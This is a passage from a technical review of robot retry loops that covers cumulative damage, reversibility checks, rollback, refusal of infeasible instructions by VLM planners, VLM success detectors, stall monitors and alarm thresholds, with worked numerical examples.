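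Each of the position-only policy's grasps of tomatoes and peppers counted as a success, but after ten trials the produce was noticeably "mushy", which did not happen with the force policy. Xie and colleagues left the grasps marked as successes because how soft is too soft depends on the user. They judged the damage by eye on a few kinds of produce, so the result shows that damage from harmless-looking grasps can accumulate, but not how fast. The position-only policy applied a constant 2 N, so a 3 N limit on grip force would have allowed all of those grasps.

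The force policy gripped more gently but let objects slip seven times, compared with three for the position-only policy. If each slip leads to another grasp, a softer grip lowers the harm per grasp but may raise the number of grasps, and the total damage to the tomato is the product of the two.

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, built a running damage total into two robot simulators. Every part of every object, and of the robot, starts with a health of 100 and loses points as the episode goes on. An object is only as healthy as its worst part. In each time step, the mechanical damage is

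d = Λ · max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − E, 0)

where F∥ is the contact force in line with the part's acceleration (knocks and drops) and F⊥ the remaining force (squeezing and steady pressing). The weights α and β reflect that a paper cup, for example, resists a drop better than a squeeze. E is the load below which nothing happens, and Λ sets how fast damage accumulates above it. One of the two simulators also counts damage from heat and liquids.

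Suppose E is 10 and Λ is 0.5. A part loses 10 points in an attempt that puts a load of 14 on it for five time steps, so ten such attempts take it from 100 to zero. A load of 9 removes no points, however often the robot repeats it. The formula therefore adds up the damage from heavy loads but misses the slow softening of the tomatoes, unless someone sets E below the load of an ordinary grip. The simulated gears in *FORGE-plus* had the same limitation.

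Engineers who design parts for repeated loads often use Miner's rule, which counts small loads too:

D = Σ nᵢ/Nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of loads of a given size, and Nᵢ is the number of such loads that would break the part. The part should fail when D reaches about 1. Suppose a plastic clip breaks after 20 pushes at 8 N or after 5 at 12 N. Six pushes at 8 N and four at 12 N then give D = 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, so the clip has probably broken. The rule is rough even for metal, and using it for tomatoes would require measuring Nᵢ by repeatedly squeezing tomatoes until they break.

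The robot's own parts wear in different ways. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat produced in its windings is proportional to the square of the current, so pressing twice as hard produces about four times the heat. An arm pushing against a stuck box can overheat without moving, and if the next attempt begins before the motor has cooled, the motor starts at a higher temperature. Gears wear as they turn, and rubber fingers wear as they slip. Wear on a tactile sensor matters more than its price suggests, because the robot may rely on that sensor to limit its force.

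A developer will probably have to measure how fast all this happens on a robot that retries for hours. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes good data on failed contacts and near misses as scarce.

### States the robot cannot undo

Retrying only makes sense if the robot can return to a state where the task is still possible. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) turned that condition into a test that a program can run before every action. They trained two policies together in simulation. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to restore the starting state.

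Before the robot carries out an action a in state s, the program checks Q_reset(s, a), an estimate of how well the reset policy could recover afterwards. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, this estimate is the probability that the reset will work. When it falls below a threshold Q_min, the program discards the action and the reset policy takes over.

In one task, a robot pushed a puck that it could knock out of its workspace. With the test in place, the robot learned somewhat more slowly but reached the same performance with half as many manual resets. In a small grid-world example, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training.

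The estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar states, where a robot most needs it. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained several estimators and compared three rules: stopping when all the estimates fell below the threshold, when their average did, or when any one did. The last rule is the most cautious and makes sense near a glass, but it also blocks more actions that would have been fine.

If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the program treats the state as irreversible and calls for a manual reset. This practical rule doesn't prove that the state is irreversible, because a better reset policy might have succeeded. On a real robot, a high N also increases the risk of damage, since each failed reset can push, scrape or topple something.

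A state can also be reversible in this sense and still be worse than before. The robot can put a bruised tomato back exactly where it found it and pass a reset test based on position, so the test also needs a damage count. Most deployed policies have no trained reset policy, but a supervisor can use a cruder test between attempts by checking that every object the task needs is still upright, within reach and visible.

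### Cutting an attempt short and backing up

Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is Robotic*, developed Bellman-Guided Retrials, which ends a poor attempt early. They train a second model, on the same demonstrations as the policy, to estimate how much of the task remains, in the simplest form as a number of steps. If the model estimated 40 steps and the robot has since taken 10, about 30 should be left. If the new estimate is 38, the attempt has fallen behind, so the program withdraws the arm and starts another.

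In simulated grasping, the program sometimes detected a failure before the robot tried to lift an object it was holding badly, which lowered the risk of knocking the object off the table. In an example with a plastic lime, the program detected the failure later, a few frames after the lime had slipped from the gripper, but still early enough to keep the robot from continuing with an empty hand.

The program also steers the next attempt away from past failures. It stores the arm's position at each failure, draws several candidate motions from the policy and picks the one that stays farthest from the stored positions. Without this step, a simulated robot facing an invisible obstacle often kept trying the same blocked places. The complete method raised average success by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and by more than 50 on a real arm, where each result came from 20 trials.

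The program stores where the arm was but not where the object was, which is a weakness when the scene is becoming disordered. If a failed grasp pushes a cup three centimetres to the left, a stored position may now be the right place to grasp, and the program will avoid it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less suited to changing scenes.

Withdrawing the arm is a simple form of going back. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot a list of earlier positions to return to. A predictor uses camera images, joint readings and the policy's proposed action to estimate how likely a hazard is and how soon it may occur. It makes separate estimates for the arm (collisions, getting stuck, uncontrolled motion) and for objects (drops, topples, disturbing a non-target object). About once a second, another program decides whether to continue, save the current arm position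 or roll back to a saved one. A rollback follows a path that the program has checked for collisions, and the policy then tries again from the saved position.

Lou and colleagues tested the VLA pi-0 on 24 simulated tasks, running each task 16 times. The table shows the percentage of episodes that succeeded and, for each kind of hazard, the percentage in which it occurred.

| Response to predicted risk | Success | Arm hazard | Object hazard |
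|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 20.8 | 30.2 |
| Draw a new action on the spot | 60.4 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| Roll back, then try again | 59.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Trying a new action on the spot helped the arm little, presumably because an arm wedged between two objects stays wedged whichever way it pushes next. It has to back out first. On real arms, over three tasks with 25 runs each, hazards fell by about 78% on average, while the success rate stayed about the same.

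Rollback returns the arm to an earlier position but doesn't restore the scene. A cup that the arm has tipped over stays tipped, and Lou and colleagues count it as a hazard or a failure. In simulation, the system could also restore a saved state as a fallback, which may undo more than a real arm can. If the policy always makes the same mistake from the same position, rollback becomes another retry loop, with more arm travel in each cycle, so the system has waiting periods and a limit on rollbacks.

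### What success rates and safety costs leave out

A robot can complete its task and leave a mess behind. In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 97 simulated tasks to find out how often this happens. Each task has a safe solution and a more direct, unsafe one, and a program scores safety separately from success.

In 27 tasks the danger exists before the robot touches anything. For example, a bottle may be standing on a coffee can that the robot is told to move onto a plate. The robot fails the safety check if it moves the can before making the bottle safe. Another 40 tasks check for unsafe behavior during the motion, such as knocking over a stack of cans or carrying a dumbbell too close to a pair of glasses. The last 30 check whether anything slides, rolls or falls in the five seconds after the task counts as complete, while the simulator holds the robot still.

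Four policies, among them pi-0.5, completed 33.7% of their runs under the ordinary instructions but only 9.8% safely, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. The unsafe share of successes was roughly 87% for dangers present at the start, 51% for dangers during the motion and 84% for dangers in the state left behind. These results show that a success count is a poor measure of what happens to the scene, but the rates don't describe ordinary kitchens, because Luo and colleagues designed every task to encourage unsafe shortcuts.

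Telling the robots in general terms to be safe barely raised the rate of safe successes, from 9.8% to 10.1%. Describing the specific danger lowered it to 5.9%, mainly because the robots completed fewer tasks overall.

The starting dangers matter especially for retries, because a failed attempt can create one. Luo and colleagues placed the bottle on the can deliberately, but a robot that fumbles a grasp may leave a bottle leaning against the box it will pull next. A supervisor that inspects the scene only after success would miss this hazard. The five-second wait is just as useful after a failure, before the robot tries again.

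A low count of violations can make a policy look safer than it is. GR00T N1.7 left an unsafe final state in only 39% of the relevant runs, the lowest share of the four policies, but it completed just 10.6% of all its runs. Luo and colleagues suggest that it may have looked safer partly because it rarely got as far as putting anything down.

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, illustrate the same problem with three runs of one simulated task, in which a mobile robot had to find an apple. The simulator kept a running safety cost for each:

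- The unmodified policy kept retrying forward moves that failed, and ended without reaching the apple at a cost of 23.
- A method that favoured actions with a larger predicted safety margin in the short term stopped early, at a cost of 3, also without the apple.
- The method of Nguyen and colleagues replaced some of the failed moves with turns and backward moves, and reached the apple at a cost of 11.

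Ranking by cost alone would put the robot that stopped early first. A grasping episode showed the same pattern. When told to fetch a houseplant, the unmodified policy picked up a book at a cost of 19, the short-term method ended up holding nothing at a cost of 3, and the third method picked up the plant at a cost of 12.

Nguyen and colleagues chose these episodes as illustrations, and their averages are less one-sided. In 172 fetching episodes with a policy that had no special safety training, the short-term method completed 30.8% at an average cost of 3.0, and their method completed 51.2% at 10.8. The total cost per completed task was about 10 for the short-term method and 21 for theirs, so the short-term method's lower cost wasn't only a result of finishing less often. Which robot is preferable depends on how much an unfinished task matters to the user, and a reviewer needs the completion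 rate, the total cost and the cost per completed task to decide.

An action can look safe and still lead to a dead end, so the method estimates how well things are likely to go after each action, based partly on the record of recent failures and collisions. The estimate is a rough heuristic, but a failed attempt lowers it for repeating the same action, an adjustment that a policy without memory cannot make.

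### A record for each attempt

The survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues describes force safety as limits over time on the size of the force, its rate of change and its impulse (force multiplied by duration). These quantities are a reasonable starting point for a log, but a practical log also has to include the robot and the scene, and the supervisor has to combine the entries in different ways.

| Record for each attempt | Harm it helps to catch | How to combine attempts |
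|---|---|---|
| Peak force, for the arm and the grip | Cracks, crushing | Keep the highest and count the near misses |
| Time above a force threshold | Bruising, slow bending | Add up |
| Joint travel | Worn gears and cables | Add up over the robot's life |
| Motor temperature | Overheating | Use the latest reading |
| Objects displaced | Disorder, lost reach | Compare with the scene before the first attempt |

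Joint travel is the total angle through which the joints have turned, counting turns in both directions. It hardly changes while an arm presses on a stuck box, so it can't replace the time spent above a force threshold. That threshold should be well below the force that does damage in a single application, or the log will exclude the same small loads as the *OopsieVerse* formula.

An invented example shows how the total effect of several attempts can be unacceptable even when each attempt stays within its limits. The robot is again pushing a food box onto a fridge shelf, but now a jar stands beside the box, with its centre 5 cm from the shelf's edge. Each attempt may reach 10 N, spend up to 2 seconds above 5 N and move any other object by up to 2 cm. No motor may exceed 60 °C. Each attempt peaks at 8 N, spends 1.5 seconds above 5 N, warms the hottest motor by 3.5 °C and shifts the jar 1.2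 cm towards the edge.

| Attempts so far | Highest force (N) | Total time above 5 N (s) | Motor temperature (°C) | Total shift of the jar (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.5 | 43.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.0 | 47.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 50.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 8 | 7.5 | 57.5 | Over the edge |

The fifth push is no harder or longer than the first and moves the jar no further before it tips. A program that compares each scene only with the previous one would detect four acceptable 1.2 cm shifts, then a fallen jar.

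The supervisor can also enforce limits for the whole episode, here a total of 6 seconds above 5 N and 4 cm of movement for any object that isn't part of the task. If it checks these totals after each attempt, it stops the robot after the fourth, when the jar is 2 mm from tipping. Checking before each attempt is better. Nguyen and colleagues give the general rule. If d is the total allowance and C is the amount used so far, the robot should act only if the further amount it expects to use is no more than d − C. After three attempts, the jar has 0.4 cm of its allowance left and the next push is likely to use 1.2 cm, so the robot should stop. The estimate needs a margin because a retry can go worse than the attempts before it.

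The supervisor should keep these totals separate and stop when any one of them reaches its limit. If they were combined into a single score, a cool motor could offset the risk from a jar about to fall, and the robot could keep retrying.

The totals also need to carry over from one episode to the next. If someone presses restart after five failed grasps, the attempt counter may go back to zero, but the tomato has still been squeezed five times. Its squeeze count should reset only when someone replaces the tomato, and the total for finger wear only when someone replaces the fingers.

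## Recognising impossible tasks, failed attempts and stalls

A supervisor that keeps running totals of force, wear and disorder can stop a robot when any of them reaches its limit, but it can't tell from these totals whether the task was impossible or already finished. It can stop the robot much earlier if it can also tell whether the task is possible, whether an attempt worked and whether the robot is making progress.

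### Can the task be done?

Recognising an impossible task before the arm moves avoids the time and possible damage of a failed attempt. Some robots use a vision-language model (VLM) to plan for the learned policy that controls the arm. A VLM takes images and text and outputs text, so it can output a refusal, which a policy that outputs only motions cannot do.

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested how often VLMs decline instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. They paired 1,250 images from five robotics datasets with 6,069 such instructions. The last column of the table shows how often the instructions were declined, pooled across six VLMs. Refusing, asking for clarification and proposing something else all counted as declining.

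| Category | Example | Instructions | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | Hand over a rubber duck that isn't there | 1,250 | 41.3 |
| Ambiguous object | Move "the wooden block" when there are several | 420 | 2.6 |
| Underspecified request | "Move that over there", with no clue to what or where | 1,246 | 12.0 |
| Personal preference | Hand over the user's favorite drink | 242 | 25.0 |
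| Physical impossibility | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 50 | 9.3 |
| Missing capability | Find out whether an orange smells bad, without a sense of smell | 1,067 | 17.9 |
| Contradiction | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 23.7 |
| False premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 957 | 11.6 |

The best of the six, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, declined 16.5%. Extra reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 Mini, which declined 14.2% with reasoning switched off and 9.8% at the highest setting. When the larger GPT-5.4 failed to decline, it most often picked one plausible object and carried on (964 cases), treated a doubtful object as clearly identified (702) or described an object that was not in the picture (430).

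Not every category leads to a retry loop. If someone tells a robot to move "the block" and there are four, it will probably move the wrong one and stop. A missing object or a physical impossibility is worse, because no attempt can succeed and the robot may keep trying. Only 50 of the instructions are physically impossible, so the 9.3% is a rough figure, but even the best model declined just 13 of them. False premises also matter, because a robot that has closed a drawer but wrongly registers a failure will next try to close a closed drawer, and the VLMs seldom declined instructions of that kind.

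Much of this weakness came from the prompt. The standard prompt told each model to say what it would do to complete the task and did not mention declining. Yeke and colleagues then added a list of situations in which the robot should not act, and tested it on 1,000 of the instructions. The share of instructions declined rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding worked examples raised the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%.

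These figures don't show how many ordinary tasks the new prompt would block, because every instruction in the benchmark should be refused. A program that refused everything would score 100%. A developer who adopts such a prompt should also run it on a few hundred feasible tasks and count the refusals.

The benchmark also uses still images, whereas a real robot can look around. Yeke and colleagues counted 287 answers as failures because GPT-5.4 planned to search for an object it could not see and then pick it up. A robot with a movable camera can reasonably search for a missing object, provided something ends the search.

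A learned policy can also decline an instruction if its developers give it an output for doing so, though most VLAs are designed without one. *End-to-End Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ELLSA, a model that outputs speech and motion together. For each second of sound and single camera frame it receives, it outputs a few words or silence, along with a second of motion. In training, it learned to reject four kinds of defective instruction (visual, semantic, motion and out-of-context) and to stop when someone interrupts with a phrase such as "Pause here". The paper mentions two earlier policies, RationalVLA and IVA, that can also reject instructions.

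None of these checks would have helped the robot with the food box, because the lid that blocked it was out of the cameras' view. Many ordinary tasks are impossible for reasons that show only on contact, such as a locked drawer, a seized screw, a plug with a bent pin or a carton too heavy to lift. The benchmark can't include these tasks, because its rule for physical impossibility compares the visible size of an object with the size of the container it should go into.

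For such tasks, the first attempt has to test whether the task is feasible. The robot can approach slowly under a low force limit and record where the motion stopped and how much force it met. If the box twice stops three centimetres short with the same resistance, the supervisor has evidence of an obstacle, which a photograph could not have provided. The jam and hover detectors in *FORGE-plus* use this kind of evidence.

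### Did the attempt work?

After an attempt, the supervisor must decide whether to accept the result or order a retry. Many developers leave this judgement to a VLM that receives the instruction and a recording of the attempt. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured how reliable such judgements are by testing 13 VLM-based detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. About three-quarters of the failures were unstaged.

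The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of successes recognised + share of failures recognised)

A detector that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, however many failures the test contains. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across the sources. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that appears in many robotics papers, averaged 0.69.

Five of the detectors were models that researchers had trained specifically to recognise robot failures. They scored between 0.50 and 0.63, and each scored lower than the general model its developers had started from, though for two of them the gap was tiny. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in its own test were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. On a balanced sample in *FailBench*, it labelled all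 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. A robot that relied on it would go on repeating tasks it had already completed. Anyone reviewing a success detector should therefore ask for the share of successes and the share of failures it labels correctly, as separate figures measured on the robot's own tasks.

How well the detectors worked depended more on the kind of evidence than on the kind of robot. When the outcome depended on which object had moved where, the best detectors did well, scoring 0.90 and 0.95 on one set of staged failures. In assembly tasks, where success depends on whether a part is properly seated, no detector scored above 0.60. The difference between a seated peg and one that stopped just short may cover only a few dozen pixels. VLM checkers are therefore weakest in tight-fitting work, where a needless retry is also most likely to break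 something.

Navasardyan and colleagues found that doubtful cases tend to be judged successful. One source consists of 30 scripted kitchen episodes, all of which failed. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 of the failures in the main test and 17 in a later run with settings that reduce randomness.

The researchers also read some of the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the second-best detector. In one episode, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl and the apple appeared in no later frame, but the model described it as clearly visible in the bowl. In another, one camera view seemed to show a cluster of grapes between the robot's fingers, while two other views showed it on the table, and the model labelled the attempt a success. The model also passed attempts in which the goal was unreachable throughout, for example because the bowl was upside down. This inspection followed no fixed protocol,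 so it gives no error rates, but it shows that an impossible task can pass the feasibility check and then the success check.

Several obvious remedies helped only a little. When Gemini 3 Flash first cropped the recording to the part that decides the outcome, its average score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote among the three best detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best detector alone, and cost about three times as much. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be a solution either, since Gemma's wrong verdicts came with longer reasoning than its right ones.

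*FailBench* did not test force or sound, although four of its sources recorded one or the other. A robot often has more direct evidence than video. If the fingers close completely after a grasp, there is nothing between them, and if the wrist sensor registers no extra weight after a lift, the object is probably still on the table. A supervisor can run these checks first and use the VLM for what they can't detect, such as whether the robot picked up the right object.

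A policy may never end its attempt, as when pi-0.5 kept pushing with the grape already in its gripper. The supervisor therefore has to check for success while the robot is still moving, rather than only at the end of an attempt, and stop the robot when the check is positive. However, each extra check is another chance of a false verdict.

### What a 77% checker does to retries

Suppose a checker recognises 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and the supervisor orders a retry whenever the checker reports a failure. This matches the best average in *FailBench*, except that real detectors don't make both errors equally often. Suppose also that 60% of attempts succeed. In 100 attempts, the outcomes are on average:

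| | Checker reports success | Checker reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60 real successes | 46.2 accepted correctly | 13.8 repeated although done |
| 40 real failures | 9.2 accepted wrongly | 30.8 repeated correctly |

In about 14% of attempts, the robot retries a task it has already completed. These unnecessary retries make up 31% of the 44.6 that the checker triggers per 100 attempts. With the same checker, that share rises as the policy improves. If 90% of attempts succeed, 73% of the reported failures are false, so most retries disturb finished work.

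On an impossible task, every attempt fails, and each one has a 23% chance of passing as a success. The average number of attempts before the first false success is

1 / 0.23 ≈ 4.3

The chance that the robot has falsely reported success is 54% after three attempts and 93% after ten. The loop ends when the robot reports that it has completed the impossible task, and someone reading the log may never learn that it failed.

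These figures for impossible tasks assume that the checker's errors are independent, meaning that a wrong verdict on one attempt doesn't change the chance of a wrong verdict on the next. That is doubtful when the camera, the scene and the failure are the same each time. If the checker instead gave the same verdict on every attempt at a given task, 23% of impossible tasks would end with a false success after the first attempt, and the other 77% would never end. Real checkers probably fall between full independence and identical verdicts, so the average of 4.3 attempts can't serve as a retry limit.

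Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which error a checker tends to make. All three checkers below score 0.77. The third column again assumes that 60% of attempts succeed, and the last column assumes that errors are independent.

| Successes recognised | Failures recognised | Attempts repeated although done | Average attempts before a false success on an impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59% | 3% | 2.4 |
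| 77% | 77% | 14% | 4.3 |
| 59% | 95% | 25% | 20 |

The checker in the top row suits a fragile object that the robot should not touch again without good reason. The checker in the bottom row suits a task where a false report of success would be serious, such as closing a freezer door, but it needs a firm limit on attempts because it rarely ends an impossible task. In ambiguous cases, Navasardyan and colleagues found a tendency that resembles the top row.

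### Is the robot getting anywhere?

A success check shows whether the robot has finished, but not whether it is making progress. An arm pressed against a shelf and an arm halfway through a slow insertion would both fail the check, so the supervisor has to measure progress to tell them apart.

Movement is a poor measure, as the stall test in *FIT-MAC* illustrates, because an arm can keep moving and missing. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex*, compare the robot's recent observations with successful episodes of the same task instead. *Reflex* is mainly a way to save computing time. It stores motions from successful episodes and reuses them in similar situations, so that the robot does not have to run the full policy at every decision. Since small errors in reused motions can add up until the robot stalls, the system includes a stall check, which works as follows:

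1. At every decision in a successful episode, the system stores a short list of numbers that summarises the camera images and the robot's own joint and gripper readings.
2. During a new run, it computes the same kind of list for each of the last few observations.
3. It matches these observations to positions in a stored episode so that the total difference is as small as possible. Positions may repeat or skip ahead, which allows for slower and faster runs, but they may not go backwards.
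4. It takes the distance between the first and last matched positions as the progress made, and adjusts it for the length of the episode and the time covered.
5. It compares this progress with a threshold for the task. In successful episodes, 90% of such stretches lie above the threshold.

In symbols, step 3 looks for positions j₀ ≤ j₁ ≤ … ≤ jₘ that minimise

Σ d(qₖ, z_jₖ)

where qₖ is the k-th recent observation, z_jₖ the stored observation at position jₖ and d the difference between them.

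An invented example shows why the order matters. In a stored episode of 20 decisions, the robot approaches the cup at positions 5 to 8, grasps it at 9 and 10, and then lifts it. If a robot's last five observations match positions 6, 7, 9, 10 and 12, it has advanced six positions, or 30% of the episode. If a robot instead approaches, misses, backs off and approaches again, its observations might match positions 6, 8, 6, 7 and 6 when each is matched separately. Because the positions may not go backwards, the best ordered match stays near position 6 and advances by at most one position, or 5%, even though the arm may have moved just as far as in the first case.

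Lin and colleagues tested the check on long simulated household tasks, using a version of the system that otherwise relied entirely on stored motions. The check raised the success rate of pi-0.5 from 84.6% to 86.2% and of a diffusion policy from 78.6% to 85.8%. These figures measure task success, so they don't show what share of stalls the check detected.

When the check detects a stall, *Reflex* runs the full policy to generate a new motion. This makes sense if reused motions caused the stall, but if the policy is looping, running it again may produce another failed grasp. A supervisor meant to end retry loops therefore needs a stronger response, at least after several detections in a row.

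The method also depends on having successful episodes that resemble the current run. An unusual but sensible route around an obstacle can look like a stall because no stored episode contains it. The last millimetres of an insertion can also look like a stall, because the images hardly change while the part moves into place. If objects have been knocked over, the scene may not match any stored episode well, and the estimated progress then means little. A robot that misses a grasp and carries on empty-handed might appear to make good progress if its arm follows the usual path and the missing object barely affects the image summary.

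### Two monitors for two kinds of failure

Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), describes Sentinel, a system that uses a fast monitor to detect erratic behavior and a slower one to detect a lack of progress.

The fast monitor compares successive action chunks where they overlap. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions, carries out eight and then plans again. Actions 9 to 16 of the old plan cover the same moments as actions 1 to 8 of the new one. If the robot is in a familiar situation, the two plans should roughly agree. If one plan goes left around an obstacle and the other goes right, the robot may hit it.

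Comparing one old plan with one new plan would be misleading, because many policies choose at random between equally good routes. The monitor therefore draws a whole batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance D between the old batch and the new one. It adds up these distances over the run:

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

The monitor raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold. The running sum detects both a robot that is always slightly inconsistent and one that makes a few sharp reversals.

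The slow monitor is a VLM that classifies the run as fine or failing, based on the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. In simulated box-closing tests, GPT-4o flagged every run as a failure, even the successful ones, when it received only a single image. With the video, it passed 91% of the successful runs.

Each monitor misses much of what the other detects. The consistency check does not flag a policy whose plans are consistent but wrong, so it can miss a retry loop. An arm that makes the same failed grasp forty times, or keeps pushing a box against a hidden lid, may produce nearly the same plans throughout. In simulations where most failures involved a lack of progress, the check found only 44% of the failures. Adding the VLM raised this to 93% but increased false alarms by 7%.

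The VLM missed some erratic movements that were hard to see in the video, and it was slow. On the ordinary version of the box-closing task, the consistency check took an average of 7.2 seconds to detect a failure, while the VLM took 21.2 seconds. GPT-4o needed about 14 seconds to answer. Agia considers this acceptable because a lack of progress doesn't require an immediate response. But a robot that makes an attempt every five seconds could make nearly three more while waiting for the answer, so the delay is acceptable only if the force ceiling and the damage limits hold in the meantime.

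Agia tested the system on ten successful and ten failed runs of a real robot pushing a chair under a table. The consistency check detected eight failures and the VLM nine. Together they detected all ten, with one false alarm. This is encouraging, but it covers only 20 runs of one task. In *FailBench*, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 depending on the source of the recordings, so a good result on chairs is weak evidence of how well failures would be detected with plugs or gears.

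Agia also notes that the two kinds of failure may not cover everything that can go wrong, that the combined system can raise more false alarms than either monitor alone, and that it detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them. Even a quick alarm may therefore come too late to protect a fragile object.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A lower alarm threshold detects more stalls but also interrupts more good runs. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. A false alarm wastes at least the time needed for a second look, and more if a person has to walk over. The interruption can also do damage, as when a stiff controller crushed a wedged gear in *FORGE-plus*. After a missed stall, the robot continues until something else stops it, which wastes time, causes heat and wear, and may break an object.

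Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the extra cost of missing a stall. If the probability that the robot has stalled is P, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − P)·C_false, and letting the robot continue has an expected cost of P·C_miss. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm wastes one minute and a missed stall wastes 20, the supervisor should intervene once the probability of a stall exceeds about 5%. If a false alarm wastes ten minutes because an operator has to come, the threshold rises to 33%.

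Most monitors don't output a reliable probability, so a developer has to try several thresholds and add up the time lost with each. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 runs stall, and each missed stall again wastes 20 minutes.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed stalls | Total cost if a false alarm costs 1 minute | Total cost if it costs 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 5 | 190 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
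| Medium | 45 | 10 | 245 minutes | 650 minutes |
| High | 9 | 40 | 809 minutes | 890 minutes |

The low threshold is best if the robot can check a suspected stall by itself, and the medium one is best if every alarm brings an operator. A supervisor can also use two thresholds. At the lower one, the robot retracts a little and looks again, which takes seconds. At the higher one, it stops and calls an operator.

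Percentages for different monitors are hard to compare because they may refer to different things, such as stretches of an episode or whole episodes. *Reflex* sets its threshold so that 10% of the stretches within successful episodes fall below it. If an episode contained 20 such stretches and they were independent, 88% of successful episodes would trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.9²⁰). The stretches are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it would still be far too high for a rule that stops the robot. This rate does no harm in *Reflex*, where an alarm triggers one extra run of the policy.

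Agia's threshold applies to whole runs. He computed the final total η for each of a set of successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs. That limit is guaranteed only if new successful runs resemble the original ones and the original set contains at least 19 runs. He had ten for the chair task, so even a threshold at the highest of their totals would guarantee only that at most one successful run in 11 triggers an alarm.

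Both methods can mistake a useful retry for a failure. A run in which the robot drops an object, picks it up again and finishes the job is a success, but it takes longer and contains a stretch without progress. If the developer sets the threshold using only runs without retries, the monitor will tend to interrupt these recoveries. The calibration set should therefore include successful runs with one or two retries, in roughly the proportion that occurs in real use.

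Successful runs also can't show how many stalls a monitor misses. As Agia notes, a guarantee about detecting failures would need failed runs. A developer can produce these by wedging a lid behind the box, locking the drawer or removing the object after the robot has started. The tests should include some where the robot can move freely and some where it is held still, because a monitor that recognises a frozen arm may miss an arm that keeps reaching for something it can't pick up.

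## When another attempt is likely to succeed

After a supervisor detects a failed attempt or a stall, it needs an estimate of how likely the next attempt is to succeed. A robot that just missed a cup by 3 mm has a good chance, while one reaching for the wrong cup has almost none.

### Independent and persistent failures

Some failures are due to chance, such as a grasp that lands slightly off-centre. If every attempt has the same chance of success p, whatever happened before, the attempts are independent, and the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

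Other failures have a cause that persists between attempts, such as a wrong plan or a lid hidden behind the box. The chance of success then stays near zero until something changes.

A single failure often looks the same in both cases, but a run of failures is informative. In an invented example, 30% of a robot's tasks are hopeless for its policy, and on the other 70% each attempt has an independent 60% chance. After k failures in a row, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds:

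P = 0.6 · (0.7 · 0.4ᵏ) / (0.3 + 0.7 · 0.4ᵏ)

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is hopeless | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 42% |
| 1 | 52% | 29% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% |
| 3 | 87% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 3% |

The robot gets no worse at the feasible tasks, but it completes most of them early, so an increasing share of the remaining tasks are infeasible. Five attempts complete 69% of all tasks. If every attempt independently had the 42% success rate of first attempts, five attempts would complete 93%.

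Real policies show this kind of gap. In *FAR*, Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) let a policy make up to five attempts at each of six simulated tasks. After a failure, they returned the arm to its starting pose but left the objects where they were. The policy succeeded in 47.0% of episodes on average without retries. If failures were independent, five attempts would have raised that to about 95%, but plain retries raised it to only 59.1%.

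The average combines very different results across tasks. Retrying raised success at opening a door from 46.7% to 80.7%, though results varied widely between repetitions of the experiment. In a task that involved poking a cube, it raised success only from 36.0% to 37.3%. Failures may have persisted partly because nobody reset the scene, so the disorder from a failed attempt remained for the next one. But *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a small study on a real SO-101 arm, found that attempts after a failure did no worse than other attempts.

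### What happened after each kind of failure

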